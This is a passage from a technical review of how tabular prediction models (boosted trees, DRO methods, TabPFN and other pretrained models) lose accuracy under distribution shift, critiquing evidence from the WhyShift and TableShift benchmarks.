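A loss counts as "mostly" Y|X shift when its Y|X share is more than half. If the percentages for losses above 8 points do refer to 47 pairs, eight of those pairs have a Y|X share between 50% and 60%. Liu and colleagues don't report standard errors for the shares, but in the employment tests by Cai and colleagues, the standard error of the Y|X term was as much as one point. For a loss of 8 points with a Y|X term of 4.5, a one-point error could lower the share from 56% to 44%. The choice of shared distribution can also affect the shares. Neither problem casts doubt on the result for Puerto Rico or Bogotá, but a different analysis could change the classification of some of the closer cases.

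The November 2024 revision of WhyShift still describes Y|X shifts as the most prevalent kind, but it comes from the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. Feng and colleagues' decomposition of the Nebraska to Louisiana loss, described in the previous section, provides a partial check by another team. They also traced the loss mainly to Y|X shift and to income, and Namkoong's team likewise found that the relation between income and coverage changed most in that pair. But the percentage for several hundred pairs still depends on a single group's work, because agreement on one pair can't confirm it.

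### Relative regret

DISDE divides up a loss of accuracy but does not measure how much of the loss a better model could avoid. Relative regret measures this by comparing the old model's error rate in the target with the lowest rate any model of the same type could reach there.

Relative regret is very high when the income model is transferred from California to Puerto Rico. XGBoost is wrong for 28.3% of people there, while a rule that always predicts "no" is wrong for 10.6%. The best possible model is at least as good as that rule, so the Californian model makes at least 28.3/10.6, or 2.67, times as many mistakes as the best possible model. This is a relative regret of at least 1.67.

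In the transfer from Mississippi to Hawaii, XGBoost is right for 71.2% of people. One version of DRO averaged 78.6% over ten runs, with almost no variation, probably because it predicted that no one had moved. It may therefore have done well on this pair by learning almost nothing from the columns. XGBoost could have represented the same rule, so its relative regret is at least 28.8/21.4 − 1, or 0.35.

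#### Why demographic splits gave small values

Liu and colleagues found small relative regret in the five older benchmarks they split by race and sex, and they conclude that $p(y\mid x)$ is largely the same across the groups. This is plausible because the groups within each dataset mostly live under the same laws and work in the same labour markets. Two people with the same schooling, occupation and hours are more likely to have similar incomes if they live in the same state than if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico.

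The evidence for a stable $p(y\mid x)$ is weaker than the evidence that the old model is still usable. Relative regret depends only on which predictions are wrong, so it misses any change in probability that leaves the best prediction the same. In UCI Adult, nearly nine in ten women earn less than the income threshold. For many combinations of features, the chance of a high income could double or halve between white men and non-white women, and a low income would still be the best prediction for both.

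#### A large loss with little to repair

Unlike the loss in Puerto Rico, the 11-point loss under the artificial age shift seems to arise because older workers' incomes are harder to predict, not because the model learned the wrong relation from young people. XGBoost was right for 92.6% of people in the mostly young source and 81.6% in the mostly older target. When trained and tested on ordinary samples of working Californians, it was right for 81.4%. Most of those workers are probably over 25, so a model trained directly on the older target would be unlikely to do much better than 81.6%.

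Liu and colleagues take the size of this loss as a sign that robust methods still handle X shift badly. But if about 82% is close to the best achievable from these nine columns, no training method could have prevented most of the loss.

### TableShift's correlations

Gardner and colleagues compared whole tasks instead of splitting each loss into parts. For each task, they measured how much the outcome's frequency differed between source and target. This difference had a correlation of about 0.7 with the shift gaps of all their methods, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in the gaps.

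The analysis has many points, one for each method on each task, but only fifteen different values for the change in outcome rate, so a few tasks can determine the result. For the fifteen boosted tree gaps tabulated earlier, the correlation between the size of the gap and the absolute change in outcome rate is 0.73. Public insurance, HELOC, ASSISTments and College Scorecard have the largest changes in rate, and the correlation over the other eleven tasks is only 0.19. Even among these four, a larger change in rate doesn't always come with a larger gap. The public insurance rate changed by 41 points and the model lost 14, while the ASSISTments rate changed by 26 and the model lost 34.

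Part of the correlation follows from how accuracy is calculated. If a model gives everyone the same answer, as in the childhood lead task, its accuracy gap is the same size as the change in outcome rate. The choice of tasks also contributes to the correlation, because TableShift includes only changes that make a constant answer less accurate.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that better robustness to label shift may reduce the gaps, but that depends on why the outcome rate changed. Methods for strict label shift assume a fixed $p(x\mid y)$, so they are not designed for cases where the rate changed because the mix of people is different or because similar people have different chances of the outcome. The two label shift methods in TableShift didn't eliminate the gaps and often lowered accuracy on both source and target data.

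#### The evidence for X shift

Gardner and colleagues also measured each task's change in $p(x)$ and in $p(y\mid x)$. Neither was clearly related to the shift gap. They then found that changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the change in $p(x)$, compared with about −0.2 for other forms of shift. They suggest that X shift, more than Y|X shift, may account for the part of the gaps that ID accuracy and outcome frequency don't explain. They call this finding exploratory and ask for further analysis.

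The correlation of 0.99 can't support that suggestion, because we would expect a close relation between predictions and $p(x)$ however much damage Y|X shift had done. A trained model computes its predictions from the features alone, so the distribution of predictions can change only if $p(x)$ changes. If the chance of readmission doubled for every patient in a hospital while their features stayed the same, the model's predictions would not change, even if a large share of them became wrong.

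### Whether the two studies conflict

Losses can correlate with changes in the outcome rate even when they are due entirely to Y|X shift. In the invented hospital, Target A has only an X shift and Target B has only a Y|X shift, but they would appear as the same point on a plot of losses against outcome rates. TableShift's main correlation therefore isn't evidence for one kind of shift over the other. In the transfer from California to Puerto Rico, the outcome rate changed by 30 points, and DISDE attributes 89% of the loss to Y|X shift.

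The lack of a relation between the losses and TableShift's own measure of Y|X shift challenges WhyShift more directly, but it has several possible explanations. One is that a change in $p(y\mid x)$ lowers accuracy only where it makes more of the model's predictions wrong. If the risk rises from 10% to 40% on some rows, a model that predicts "no" for them loses 30 points of accuracy on those rows. If it rises from 60% to 90%, a model that predicts "yes" gains 30 points. A measure of how far the probabilities moved could give both changes the same score. DISDE measures the effect on accuracy, so it would distinguish them.

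Comparing tasks also assumes that a given amount of measured shift lowers performance by a similar amount in every task. There is no strong reason to expect this for tables as different as hospital records, voting surveys and pupils' answers to school exercises. WhyShift avoids this assumption because it divides each loss between kinds of shift within a single pair of populations with the same columns and outcome.

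The two benchmarks may also contain different shifts. TableShift's three transfers between places lost between 1.25 and 2.58 points, so none would have met WhyShift's 5-point threshold. TableShift's larger gaps come mostly from splits by institution or by a personal trait such as disability. On those splits, DISDE could find a Y|X shift only if the developer removed the column that defines the split.

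Gardner and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of different shifts. Applying DISDE to TableShift's tasks would test disagreement better than comparing the published results, if the analyst first decided how to handle the column that defines each split. The three transfers between regions would be the simplest place to start, because the same kinds of people live in every region.

### Common, large and hard to repair

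Models for WhyShift's three census tasks had 283 large losses when moved between states, and Y|X shift accounted for most of the loss in 255 of them (90%). WhyShift has no health or credit records, so this count doesn't cover hospitals or lenders.

The most common cause of loss does not always cause the largest losses. X shift accounted for 11.2 points of the loss in the artificial age shift and 8.6 in the accident transfer to Oregon, more than the 6.8 points that Y|X shift accounted for between Mississippi and Hawaii. The largest loss in either benchmark was 34.5 points in ASSISTments, but Gardner and colleagues did not divide it between X shift and Y|X shift.

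Namkoong recommends the same remedies as Cai and colleagues, which are reweighting or new rows for X shift, and new target data or different columns for Y|X shift. Y|X shift is usually harder to correct, because the source rows contain the wrong answers for the target, however many there are. But the two income transfers don't fit this ranking neatly. The X shift to older Californians probably left very little for any of these remedies to recover. In Puerto Rico, the cause was mainly Y|X shift, yet a developer who knew only the local rate of high incomes could remove more than half of the errors by answering "no" for everyone. That would identify no high earners, so a useful repair would still need local outcomes or a column that explains the difference, such as proficiency in English.

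## Why boosted trees keep up with robustness methods

Boosted trees are trained without any information about the target distribution, yet methods designed for distribution shift rarely beat them on it. There are several possible reasons. Trees may fit the source data better and keep some of that advantage on the target. The comparisons may be unfair to DRO, because researchers have mostly run it on neural networks. Robustness methods may guard against shifts that don't occur. Trees may also suit tabular data in general, whether or not it shifts. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

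### A better fit to the source

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 methods. They conclude that improving a model's accuracy in the source will probably improve it in the target too. If so, whatever makes boosted trees accurate in the source also helps them in the target.

The idea comes from research on images. In 2021, Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted the target accuracy of many models against their source accuracy and found that the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for such lines among models trained on tables, explains that a developer who has fitted the line can use it to predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Researchers usually check the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation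 in target accuracy that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.66.

#### How pooling tasks can create a line

TableShift's correlation combines differences between models with differences between tasks, and the second kind can produce a line without any help from the first. Take three invented tasks and three models, with accuracy in the source followed by accuracy in the target:

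| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% → 88% | 94% → 90% | 93% → 92% |
| Medium | 80% → 73% | 79% → 75% | 78% → 77% |
| Hard | 65% → 58% | 64% → 60% | 63% → 62% |

Across all nine points, the correlation between source and target performance is 0.98, but only because tasks that are easy in the source are also easy in the target. Within each task the correlation is −1, because the model that does best in the source always does worst in the target. A developer who relied on the pooled trend would choose Model A for every task and average 73% in the target, while Model C would have averaged 77%.

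In TableShift, too, accuracy varies more between tasks than between good methods. Source accuracy is around 97% or higher on the unemployment, sepsis and childhood lead tasks and about 68% on hypertension, while good methods usually differ by only a few points on the same task. Gardner and colleagues also found that source accuracy and the change in outcome rate together account for 99% of the variation in target accuracy. That result has the same weakness, since both quantities vary mainly between tasks.

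The averages over nine TableShift tasks, given earlier, are better evidence because every method was tested on the same tasks. The nine methods rank in the same order in the source and the target, from CatBoost at the top to VReX at the bottom. Pooling can't explain this agreement, but part of it comes from the two intensive-care tasks, where the neural networks did badly on both source and target data.

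#### Lines within single transfers

For each of WhyShift's seven featured pairs, Liu and colleagues plotted about 4,400 trained models (22 algorithms with 200 configurations each) to see whether the points fell along a line.

| Outcome | Source → target | Larger part of the loss | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | X shift | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | X shift | 0.749 |
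| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | Y\|X shift | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | Y\|X shift | 0.379 |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi → Hawaii | Y\|X shift | 0.371 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | Y\|X shift | 0.191 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | Y\|X shift | 0.038 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that source and target accuracy are correlated when X shift dominates, and that the correlation weakens under Y|X shift. The two kinds of source-target pair do separate cleanly, but only two of the seven pairs are mainly X shift, and one of those is artificial. Among the other five, pairs with a larger share of their accuracy loss due to Y|X shift don't consistently have a weaker linear fit. DISDE attributes the whole Bogotá loss to Y|X shift, yet that pair has the highest $R^2$ of the five.

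The transfer from California to Puerto Rico shows that accuracy after a shift doesn't always rise with accuracy before it. Always predicting a low income is 17 points more accurate than XGBoost in Puerto Rico but 22 points less accurate in California. If a plot of the two accuracies includes models of both types, its points therefore can't all lie close to a rising line.

*Data Curation Matters* links spurious predictions of performance under shift to models that have collapsed to a single answer. It also plots macro F1, which weights both outcomes equally, because accuracy may not be sensitive enough when one outcome is much more common.

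A low $R^2$ over thousands of configurations doesn't show how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy among the good ones, which are the only ones a developer would consider. But two of Liu and colleagues' other results suggest that source accuracy is an imperfect guide there too. Even with one task and one source, the ranking of algorithms varied greatly from target to target. In the Puerto Rico transfer, choosing configurations by their accuracy on target data substantially improved both trees and DRO, which couldn't have happened if source accuracy had already picked out the best ones.

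Liu and colleagues suggest that a better fit explains the trees' results in WhyShift. They reject accuracy on the line, a linear relationship between models' accuracy before and after a shift, as a general rule for tabular data, but trees can benefit from a better fit even if that relationship doesn't hold in general.

### Changing the model or changing the objective

Boosted trees differ from a DRO network in both model and training objective. TableShift also includes a plain neural network with ordinary training, so the two effects can be measured separately. On the nine common tasks, switching this network to DRO lowered average target accuracy by 0.1 points, while replacing it with CatBoost, also under ordinary training, raised average target accuracy by 2.3 points. The choice of model therefore accounts for nearly all of CatBoost's 2.4-point lead over DRO.

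Without the two intensive-care tasks, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points, and the model accounts for 0.7 of those. XGBoost then has no lead, so the choice of tree library matters.

WhyShift's researchers examined the same question with many more models. In a 2024 talk, Namkoong described their analysis of 10,000 DRO models. They estimated how much target accuracy depended on the type of model (tree, linear or neural network), the set of distributions, the set's size and the rule for choosing a configuration, while allowing for differences between tasks and states. The type of model mattered most, and trees were far ahead. The set of distributions had inconsistent effects, helping for one outcome but not another.

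Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew the same conclusion from 60,000 configurations in *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, a July 2024 revision of their WhyShift paper. The 2025 revision repeats it, but successive versions of one project don't count as separate confirmations.

The confound has lasted because few researchers compared trees with other models under the same training objective. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt noted in 2022 that earlier studies of fair and robust learning often left out trees. Later studies included trees but trained them in the ordinary way. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), for example, compared five forms of DRO, applied to support vector machines or neural networks, with boosted trees that had no robust objective.

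#### Boosting for the worst case

Trees can be trained for a worst case, because boosting works in rounds. Before each round, the algorithm finds the worst allowed weights $q_i^*$ for the current predictions. The slope of the robust objective for row $i$ is then

$$q_i^*\,\frac{\partial \ell(F(x_i),y_i)}{\partial F(x_i)},$$

so the next tree fits the usual errors, but with each row counted according to its worst-case weight.

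CVaR-DRO with $\alpha=0.5$ can be applied to the ten people from the earlier boosting example, four of whom are high earners, starting again from a prediction of 0.4 for everyone. At that prediction, the high earners have the larger logarithmic losses. Each row can get at most twice its usual weight of 0.1, so the four high earners get 0.2 each and the other six share the remaining 0.2. High earners now make up 80% of the weighted data, which raises the prediction. If it passes one half, the other six have the larger losses, so they get more weight and the prediction falls. Without a column that separates the two groups, the prediction settles at exactly one half. Using trees therefore does not prevent the pessimism that an overly broad uncertainty set produces.

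Robust versions of boosted trees already exist. *A Distributionally Robust Boosting Algorithm* (2019) is older than any of the benchmarks described here. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of 79 robust methods, some of which modify LightGBM or XGBoost. The library can solve the worst-case problem exactly for linear and kernel models but only approximately for trees. The paper's timing tests don't show whether robust trees are more accurate in a new population.

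Namkoong's talk includes a partial test. The researchers used KL-DRO, which limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reweighted data and the source, to find a worst-case distribution. They then trained LightGBM and XGBoost on it. On the public coverage task, the trees' accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states but fell considerably overall. Unlike in the round-by-round procedure, the weights were fixed before training and didn't respond to the trees' mistakes.

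Across the wider set of experiments, Namkoong found that DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state. DRO is meant to give up some average accuracy to improve accuracy in that state, a trade that could be worth making for a developer who cares more about the worst state than the average one.

### Worst cases that do not occur

Namkoong objects that researchers usually choose the distance measure that defines a DRO set because it is mathematically convenient, not because it reflects how real populations differ.

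Choosing how far the set should extend is difficult even in theory. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives a limit on the error of DRO that includes two terms affected by the set's radius, $r$:

$$L\cdot\inf_{R\in \mathcal{B}(P,r)} d_W(Q,R)\;+\;\Lambda_r .$$

The first term is a constant $L$ times the Wasserstein distance $d_W$ from the target $Q$ to the nearest distribution in the set. This distance is roughly the least amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The second term is a penalty for the extra caution. Suppose the target lies 3 units from the source. A radius of 1 leaves a distance of 2, and a radius of 3 leaves none but brings a larger penalty. A radius of 6 would only increase the penalty. To choose a good radius, a developer needs some idea of how far the target is from the source, which source data alone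 can't provide.

#### The right distance in the wrong direction

A worst case always moves against the model's predictions, whereas a real shift may make some of them more accurate. Suppose 70% of graduates and 20% of other people in the source earn above some threshold, and a model predicts "above" for graduates and "below" for everyone else. If the set allows wrong predictions to count twice as much as right ones, the worst case and a poorer target might compare like this:

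| Share earning above the threshold | Source | Worst case | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 33% | 5% |

The worst-case distribution lowers the share of high earners among graduates, as the target does, but raises it among non-graduates, where the target also lowers it. A robust model is therefore trained for a population with more high earners without degrees, although they are even rarer in the target than in the source.

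Census data provides some evidence of such a mismatch. Namkoong trained a logistic regression on each state and tested these models on the worst-case distribution that a DRO model constructed from Californian data. The models had low accuracy, including the one trained on California, and Namkoong concludes that the worst case does not match real targets.

The researchers then tried building sets around known differences. In one experiment, with people under 25 as the source and older people as the target, DRO guarded only against shifts in the columns that differed most between the age groups. In another, with Nebraska as the source and Louisiana as the target, they used the finding that the relation between income and insurance had changed most. In both, performance depended heavily on which columns they selected. This suggests that the set can matter when it reflects the actual shift, but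 choosing the columns required information about the target that ordinary DRO doesn't have. Namkoong considers DRO useful when a real shift is easy to describe, such as a change in the proportions of demographic groups.

#### What a few domains can teach

With few training domains, domain generalization methods can rely on relations that look stable only by chance. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, note that IRM needs data from an adequate number of domains. Suppose 20 columns have an unstable relation to the outcome, and each has a one-in-ten chance of looking unchanged in any additional domain. On average, two of them will look stable across two training domains, and 0.2 across three.

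Training on more domains doesn't help if they all share the condition that changes in the target. TableShift's food stamps task has nine training regions, which should rule out most coincidental patterns. But if all nine have the same rule for benefits, a model can't learn from them what happens under a different rule.

A model can also avoid VReX's penalty without learning anything. One that gives everyone a probability of one half has the same logarithmic loss in every domain, so its penalty is zero. If the penalty is too strong, VReX will favour models close to this one. That may be why VReX did so badly on some TableShift tasks, although Gardner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

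The evidence for a mismatch is therefore better for DRO than for domain generalization. Researchers have constructed DRO's worst case and compared it with real states, though only in one project, using census data. The evidence of a mismatch for domain generalization consists mostly of reasoning and the methods' poor results.

### What trees do well and badly on tables

Gardner and colleagues point out that tables tend to hold processed information, such as counts and coded survey answers, instead of the raw signals that neural networks handle well. Trees have several advantages with such columns:

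- A split depends only on the order of the values. Replacing income with its logarithm leaves the possible splits unchanged, so a few millionaires can't distort the model as they might in a network that multiplies income by a weight.
- A tree can separate the codes of a categorical column with successive cut-offs, and can do this alongside columns measured in dollars or years.
- A tree ignores a column unless splitting on it reduces the error. A network normally starts with some weight on every column and has to learn which ones to ignore.

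The networks' failure on the intensive-care tasks, which have many columns and few rows, fits this account. However, these advantages help trees as much on source data as on target data, so they explain why trees perform better before the shift but not why their performance would drop less after it.

#### Flat predictions beyond the data

Trees also have a weakness that matters specifically under X shift. Their predictions stop changing once a column's value passes the last cut-off. A tree model trained only on people aged 25 or under gives a 60-year-old the same prediction as a 25-year-old who matches in every other column.

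In an extreme case, *TabularMath* (2026) turns school arithmetic problems into tables and tests models on exact answers, some larger than any in the training data. Tree ensembles, which could not predict above the training maximum, got between 0.0% and 0.2% of these larger answers right. But they also scored near zero when the test answers lay within the training range, so that limit doesn't explain most of their failure. The best of the nine tabular methods got only 7.8% of the larger answers right.

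Boosted trees' flat predictions outside the training range matter less in the main benchmarks, where the outcome is yes or no and a probability can't go above 1. Flatness can even help. A model that extended the rise in employment between ages 18 and 25 in a straight line would give an 80-year-old a probability of almost 1 of having a job.

#### An additive model that lost less than LightGBM

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a smoother model performs better when regions of the data are missing. Their model adds smooth curves for each column and smooth surfaces for each pair of columns. It ranked 11th of 29 models on ordinary regression tests.

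Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 48 regression datasets that had only numerical columns and produced usable splits for 40. For each dataset, they searched for the region where a simple model, trained on all the data outside it, made the worst predictions. The simple model was a nearest-neighbour method for 28 datasets and a support vector machine for 12. They then used the hardest splits to compare the additive model with LightGBM.

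They scored both models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model's predictions explain. It is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average. The final comparison covers 22 of the 40 datasets, and the additive model's score dropped less on 18 of those 22. Its advantage averaged 0.25, with a p-value of 0.006 from a bootstrap test and 0.023 from a t-test. It also had the higher score inside the held-out region on 16 of the 22, so its smaller drops aren't just the result of a lower starting score.

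The median advantage is only 0.12, so a few datasets have a large influence on the average. The largest advantage, 2.12, comes from a dataset of laptop prices on which both models had a negative $R^2$ in the held-out region. The researchers should have excluded this dataset under their own rules. Without it, the average falls to 0.16 but is still statistically significant at the 5% level, with a t-test p-value of about 0.03.

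The excluded datasets are a bigger problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed 12 because both models failed completely in the held-out region, but LightGBM failed less badly on 8 of these. On two of them, cpu-act and cpu-small, the additive model's $R^2$ fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. Including just those two would reverse the average result. Smooth curves can predict well across a gap in the data, but with no rows there to constrain them, their predictions can also be much further off than a tree's.

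The way Dimitriadis and colleagues created the splits may also have favoured the additive model. Nearest-neighbour methods and trees both predict from the outcomes of similar training rows, so a region chosen to be hard for nearest neighbours may also be hard for trees. The additive model's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 compared datasets with nearest-neighbour splits and 0.07 on the other six. The researchers used nearest neighbours where possible because they thought it would bias the comparison least, and six datasets are too few to show that they were wrong.

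Their explanation for the advantage is that a combination of values missing from the full table is less likely to be missing when only one or two columns are considered. A dataset might have no 30-year-old graduates who work 60 hours a week, but still have 30-year-old graduates, 30-year-olds who work 60 hours and graduates who do. An additive model can combine what it learned from each pair. The held-out regions lie inside the range of the data, so the experiment tests how models fill gaps, not how they extrapolate to people older or richer than any in the data.

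The splits also leave $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged by design, unlike the transfers between states in WhyShift, where Y|X shift accounts for most of the large losses. The study shows that trees are not the best choice for every X shift. It also supports the view that the type of model matters more than the objective, because the additive model has no robust objective and never uses rows from the target.

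### Matching rivals without being robust

The best-supported explanation is that boosted trees suit tabular data, so they start with higher accuracy and usually keep some of that advantage after a shift. Robust objectives do little to close the gap. DRO and ordinary training give almost the same results on the same network, and the worst case that DRO constructs can be unlike any real state. The broader claim that source accuracy predicts target accuracy has much less support. It seems to hold under X shift but often fails under Y|X shift.

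None of these explanations implies that trees resist shift. They lost more than 30 points on TableShift's tutoring task, and in Puerto Rico XGBoost did worse than a rule that ignores every column. Boosted trees are a sensible first choice for a new table, but a developer can't tell from their ranking against other methods whether they are accurate enough to use in the target domain.

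## Tests of pretrained tabular models under shift

In the comparisons of boosted trees with DRO, the type of model mattered more than the training objective, so a better type of model might improve performance in a new state or year. The main newer candidates are tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables and then apply to a new one, usually without retraining. Two of the best known, TabPFN and TabICL, beat boosted trees on many benchmarks without shift. There is much less evidence about how these models perform under shift, and so far it doesn't show that pretraining makes them robust.

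### How a prior-fitted network predicts

TabPFN and TabICL are prior-fitted networks (PFNs). Their developers first write a program that invents ways of generating data. Each is typically a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each variable is computed from its direct causes plus random noise. Some of the variables become the features of an artificial table, and another becomes the outcome. Pretraining then repeats four steps over millions of such tables:

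1. The program draws a random process and generates rows from it.
2. It divides them into support rows, which include the outcome, and query rows, which don't.
3. The network takes in all the rows together and outputs a probability for each query row's outcome.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the true outcomes more probable.

The weights stay fixed after pretraining. A developer gives the network labelled source rows as the support and new rows as the queries, and gets the predictions in a single pass.

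A network trained this way approximates a Bayesian average,

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

where $D$ is the set of support rows and $\theta$ is a process that could have generated them. Processes that fit the support rows well get more weight.

Suppose there are only two possible processes, equally likely at first. As in the earlier fluency example, 66% of graduates earn above a threshold in the first and 42% do in the second. If seven of ten graduates in the support rows are high earners, the first process becomes 83% likely, and the prediction for another graduate is $0.83\times0.66+0.17\times0.42=0.62$. With several hundred graduates from the source, the prediction would be very close to 0.66, but the right answer for a graduate from the target is 0.42. The network's prior includes the target's process, but the source rows rule it out for the query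 rows too, because the formula uses the same $\theta$ for both support and query rows.

*When to Trust a PFN* traces the assumption of no shift to pretraining, in which the support and query rows are independent draws from one process. To allow for Y|X shift, the formula would need a second process for the target and a prior for how it might differ from the first. A pure X shift does less damage in principle, because $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ is still correct. But the network only approximates the formula, and it was pretrained on query rows that resembled the support rows.

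### Nine models on three TableShift tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested Mitra, LimiX, TabFM, four versions of TabPFN and two of TabICL. They used TableShift's HELOC, voting and childhood lead tasks, with default settings and five random seeds.

They measure performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC suits the childhood lead task, where every method in TableShift was only as accurate as always predicting "no".

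ROC-AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower in the target than in the source. Loza and colleagues subtract target from source, so they report these gaps as positive numbers, but they are negative in the convention used here. The drop was largest for childhood lead and smallest for voting. Models that did better in the source generally did better in the target too, as in TableShift. HELOC was a partial exception, because the two TabICL versions had the best target scores despite middling source scores.

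The study concludes that label shift matters most, yet it reports the largest losses for childhood lead, which it classes as a socioeconomic shift, rather than for HELOC, which it classes as a label shift. Its use of ROC-AUC also counts against that conclusion, because ROC-AUC compares one person from each outcome group and so doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If $p(y)$ changed and $p(x\mid y)$ stayed fixed, ROC-AUC would not change.

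The gaps are also imprecise. The HELOC source test set has only 278 rows, and only about 43 of the 1,476 children in the childhood lead source test set have a high lead level. A standard approximation gives a standard error of roughly 0.04 for the source ROC-AUC in both tasks, which is larger than most models' average gap. Repeating the runs with new seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the test rows stay the same.

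Loza and colleagues conclude that the type of pretraining data, real or synthetic, doesn't determine robustness, but their grouping of models is unreliable. They place TabFM among the models pretrained on real tables, but state elsewhere that its training tables were synthetic. They also place TabPFN v2 in the real-data group, although *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's pretraining data as synthetic.

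Memory limits also made the comparison uneven. TabFM and LimiX have no results for voting, which has 37,548 training rows and 380 columns. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than the voting and childhood lead tasks provide. The biggest omission is boosted trees, the usual first choice for tabular data. Because the study doesn't test them in the same setup, it can't show whether pretrained models lose more or less performance under shift than boosted trees do.

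### Comparisons with boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues had already made that comparison for TabPFN v2, on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift that have only numerical columns. They ranked seven models on these datasets, both with and without shift, using four measures that included accuracy and ROC-AUC. A lower rank is better.

| Model | Average rank without shift | Average rank under shift |
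|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Plain neural network | 6.75 | 6.00 |

Boosted trees led both with and without shift, and TabPFN v2 dropped by only a quarter of a rank under shift. This fits the earlier finding that trees do well in the target largely because they do well in the source. XGBoost was also more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both X shift and Y|X shift, though by a smaller margin under X shift. The difference in margins is weak evidence about the effect of the kind of shift, because the two margins come from different datasets.

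The comparison may also have put TabPFN v2 at a disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues used up to 50,000 rows per dataset and Loza and colleagues put the model's limit at 10,000. Newer versions handle larger tables, so the ranks may not apply to them.

Cheng and colleagues also tested feature shift. When they altered a fifth of the columns in yes-or-no tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for TabPFN v2, 3.5 for CatBoost and 7.6 for XGBoost. They call TabPFN v2 especially vulnerable to missing columns, but it lost less accuracy than XGBoost in this test.

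*Beyond IID* (2026) compares newer models with tuned boosted trees, and some of its tasks use later data for testing. One of these is maps_router_eta_1m, a regression task with 1.25 million rows and 997 columns. After tuning, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost each had an error of 0.157. TabICLv2 had an error of 0.167, worse than a linear model's 0.163, and there were no results for TabPFN-2.6. The size of the table could explain these results as easily as the passage of time, so they are stronger evidence that boosted trees suit very large tables than that they handle shift better.

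### Pretraining on tables that change over time

Developers can add distribution shift to pretraining data that lacks it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this for changes over time. It starts with a structural causal model in which each link between variables has a weight. A second causal model uses the time period to compute changes to a few of these weights, so the relation between features and outcome drifts from one period to the next, often in several places at once. The network receives the period of each row and learns to predict later periods from earlier ones.

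Suppose the share of graduates earning above a threshold falls from 66% to 60% to 54% over three years. A model that pools the years would predict about 60% for the fourth, while one trained on tables whose distributions change over time could continue the trend and predict 48%.

Helli and colleagues pretrained the network on about 31 million synthetic tables and tested it on 18 small datasets. They compared it with alternatives including plain TabPFN, tuned boosted trees and neural networks. The table shows its results for later periods alongside those of the best alternative on each measure.

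| Test datasets | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient | Accuracy, best alternative | ROC-AUC, Drift-Resilient | ROC-AUC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic | 75.4% | 66.5% | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| 10 real | 73.6% | 71.2% | 0.822 | 0.820 |

The new model's gains were large on synthetic data but much smaller on real data, where its ROC-AUC was almost the same as plain TabPFN's, with the difference well within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues attribute part of the gap between synthetic and real results to stronger shifts in the synthetic data, and note that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The new model's probabilities were still more reliable on the real data. Its calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the best alternative.

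In Helli and colleagues' tests, plain TabPFN also beat the tuned boosted trees, whose best ROC-AUC on the real datasets was 0.796. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. Table size is a likely reason for the difference, since Helli and colleagues reduced their larger datasets to fit TabPFN.

#### A test on other kinds of shift

*When to Trust a PFN* tested the same model on 14 datasets and found that it did not close the gap between source and target. Compared with plain TabPFN, target accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. But only seven of the datasets are ordinary tables. The other seven contain photographs, tissue images or text that another network had converted into columns of numbers, and most of the damage was there. On the seven ordinary tables, target accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points:

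| Dataset | Source → target | Plain TabPFN, source | Plain TabPFN, target | Drift-Resilient, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | Lower → higher elevations | 90.4% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland → Hungarian hospital | 82.4% | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| Bank marketing | May–August → October–November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Census income | One US state → another | 79.9% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
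| Credit default | University → graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Readmission | Emergency → elective patients | 88.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
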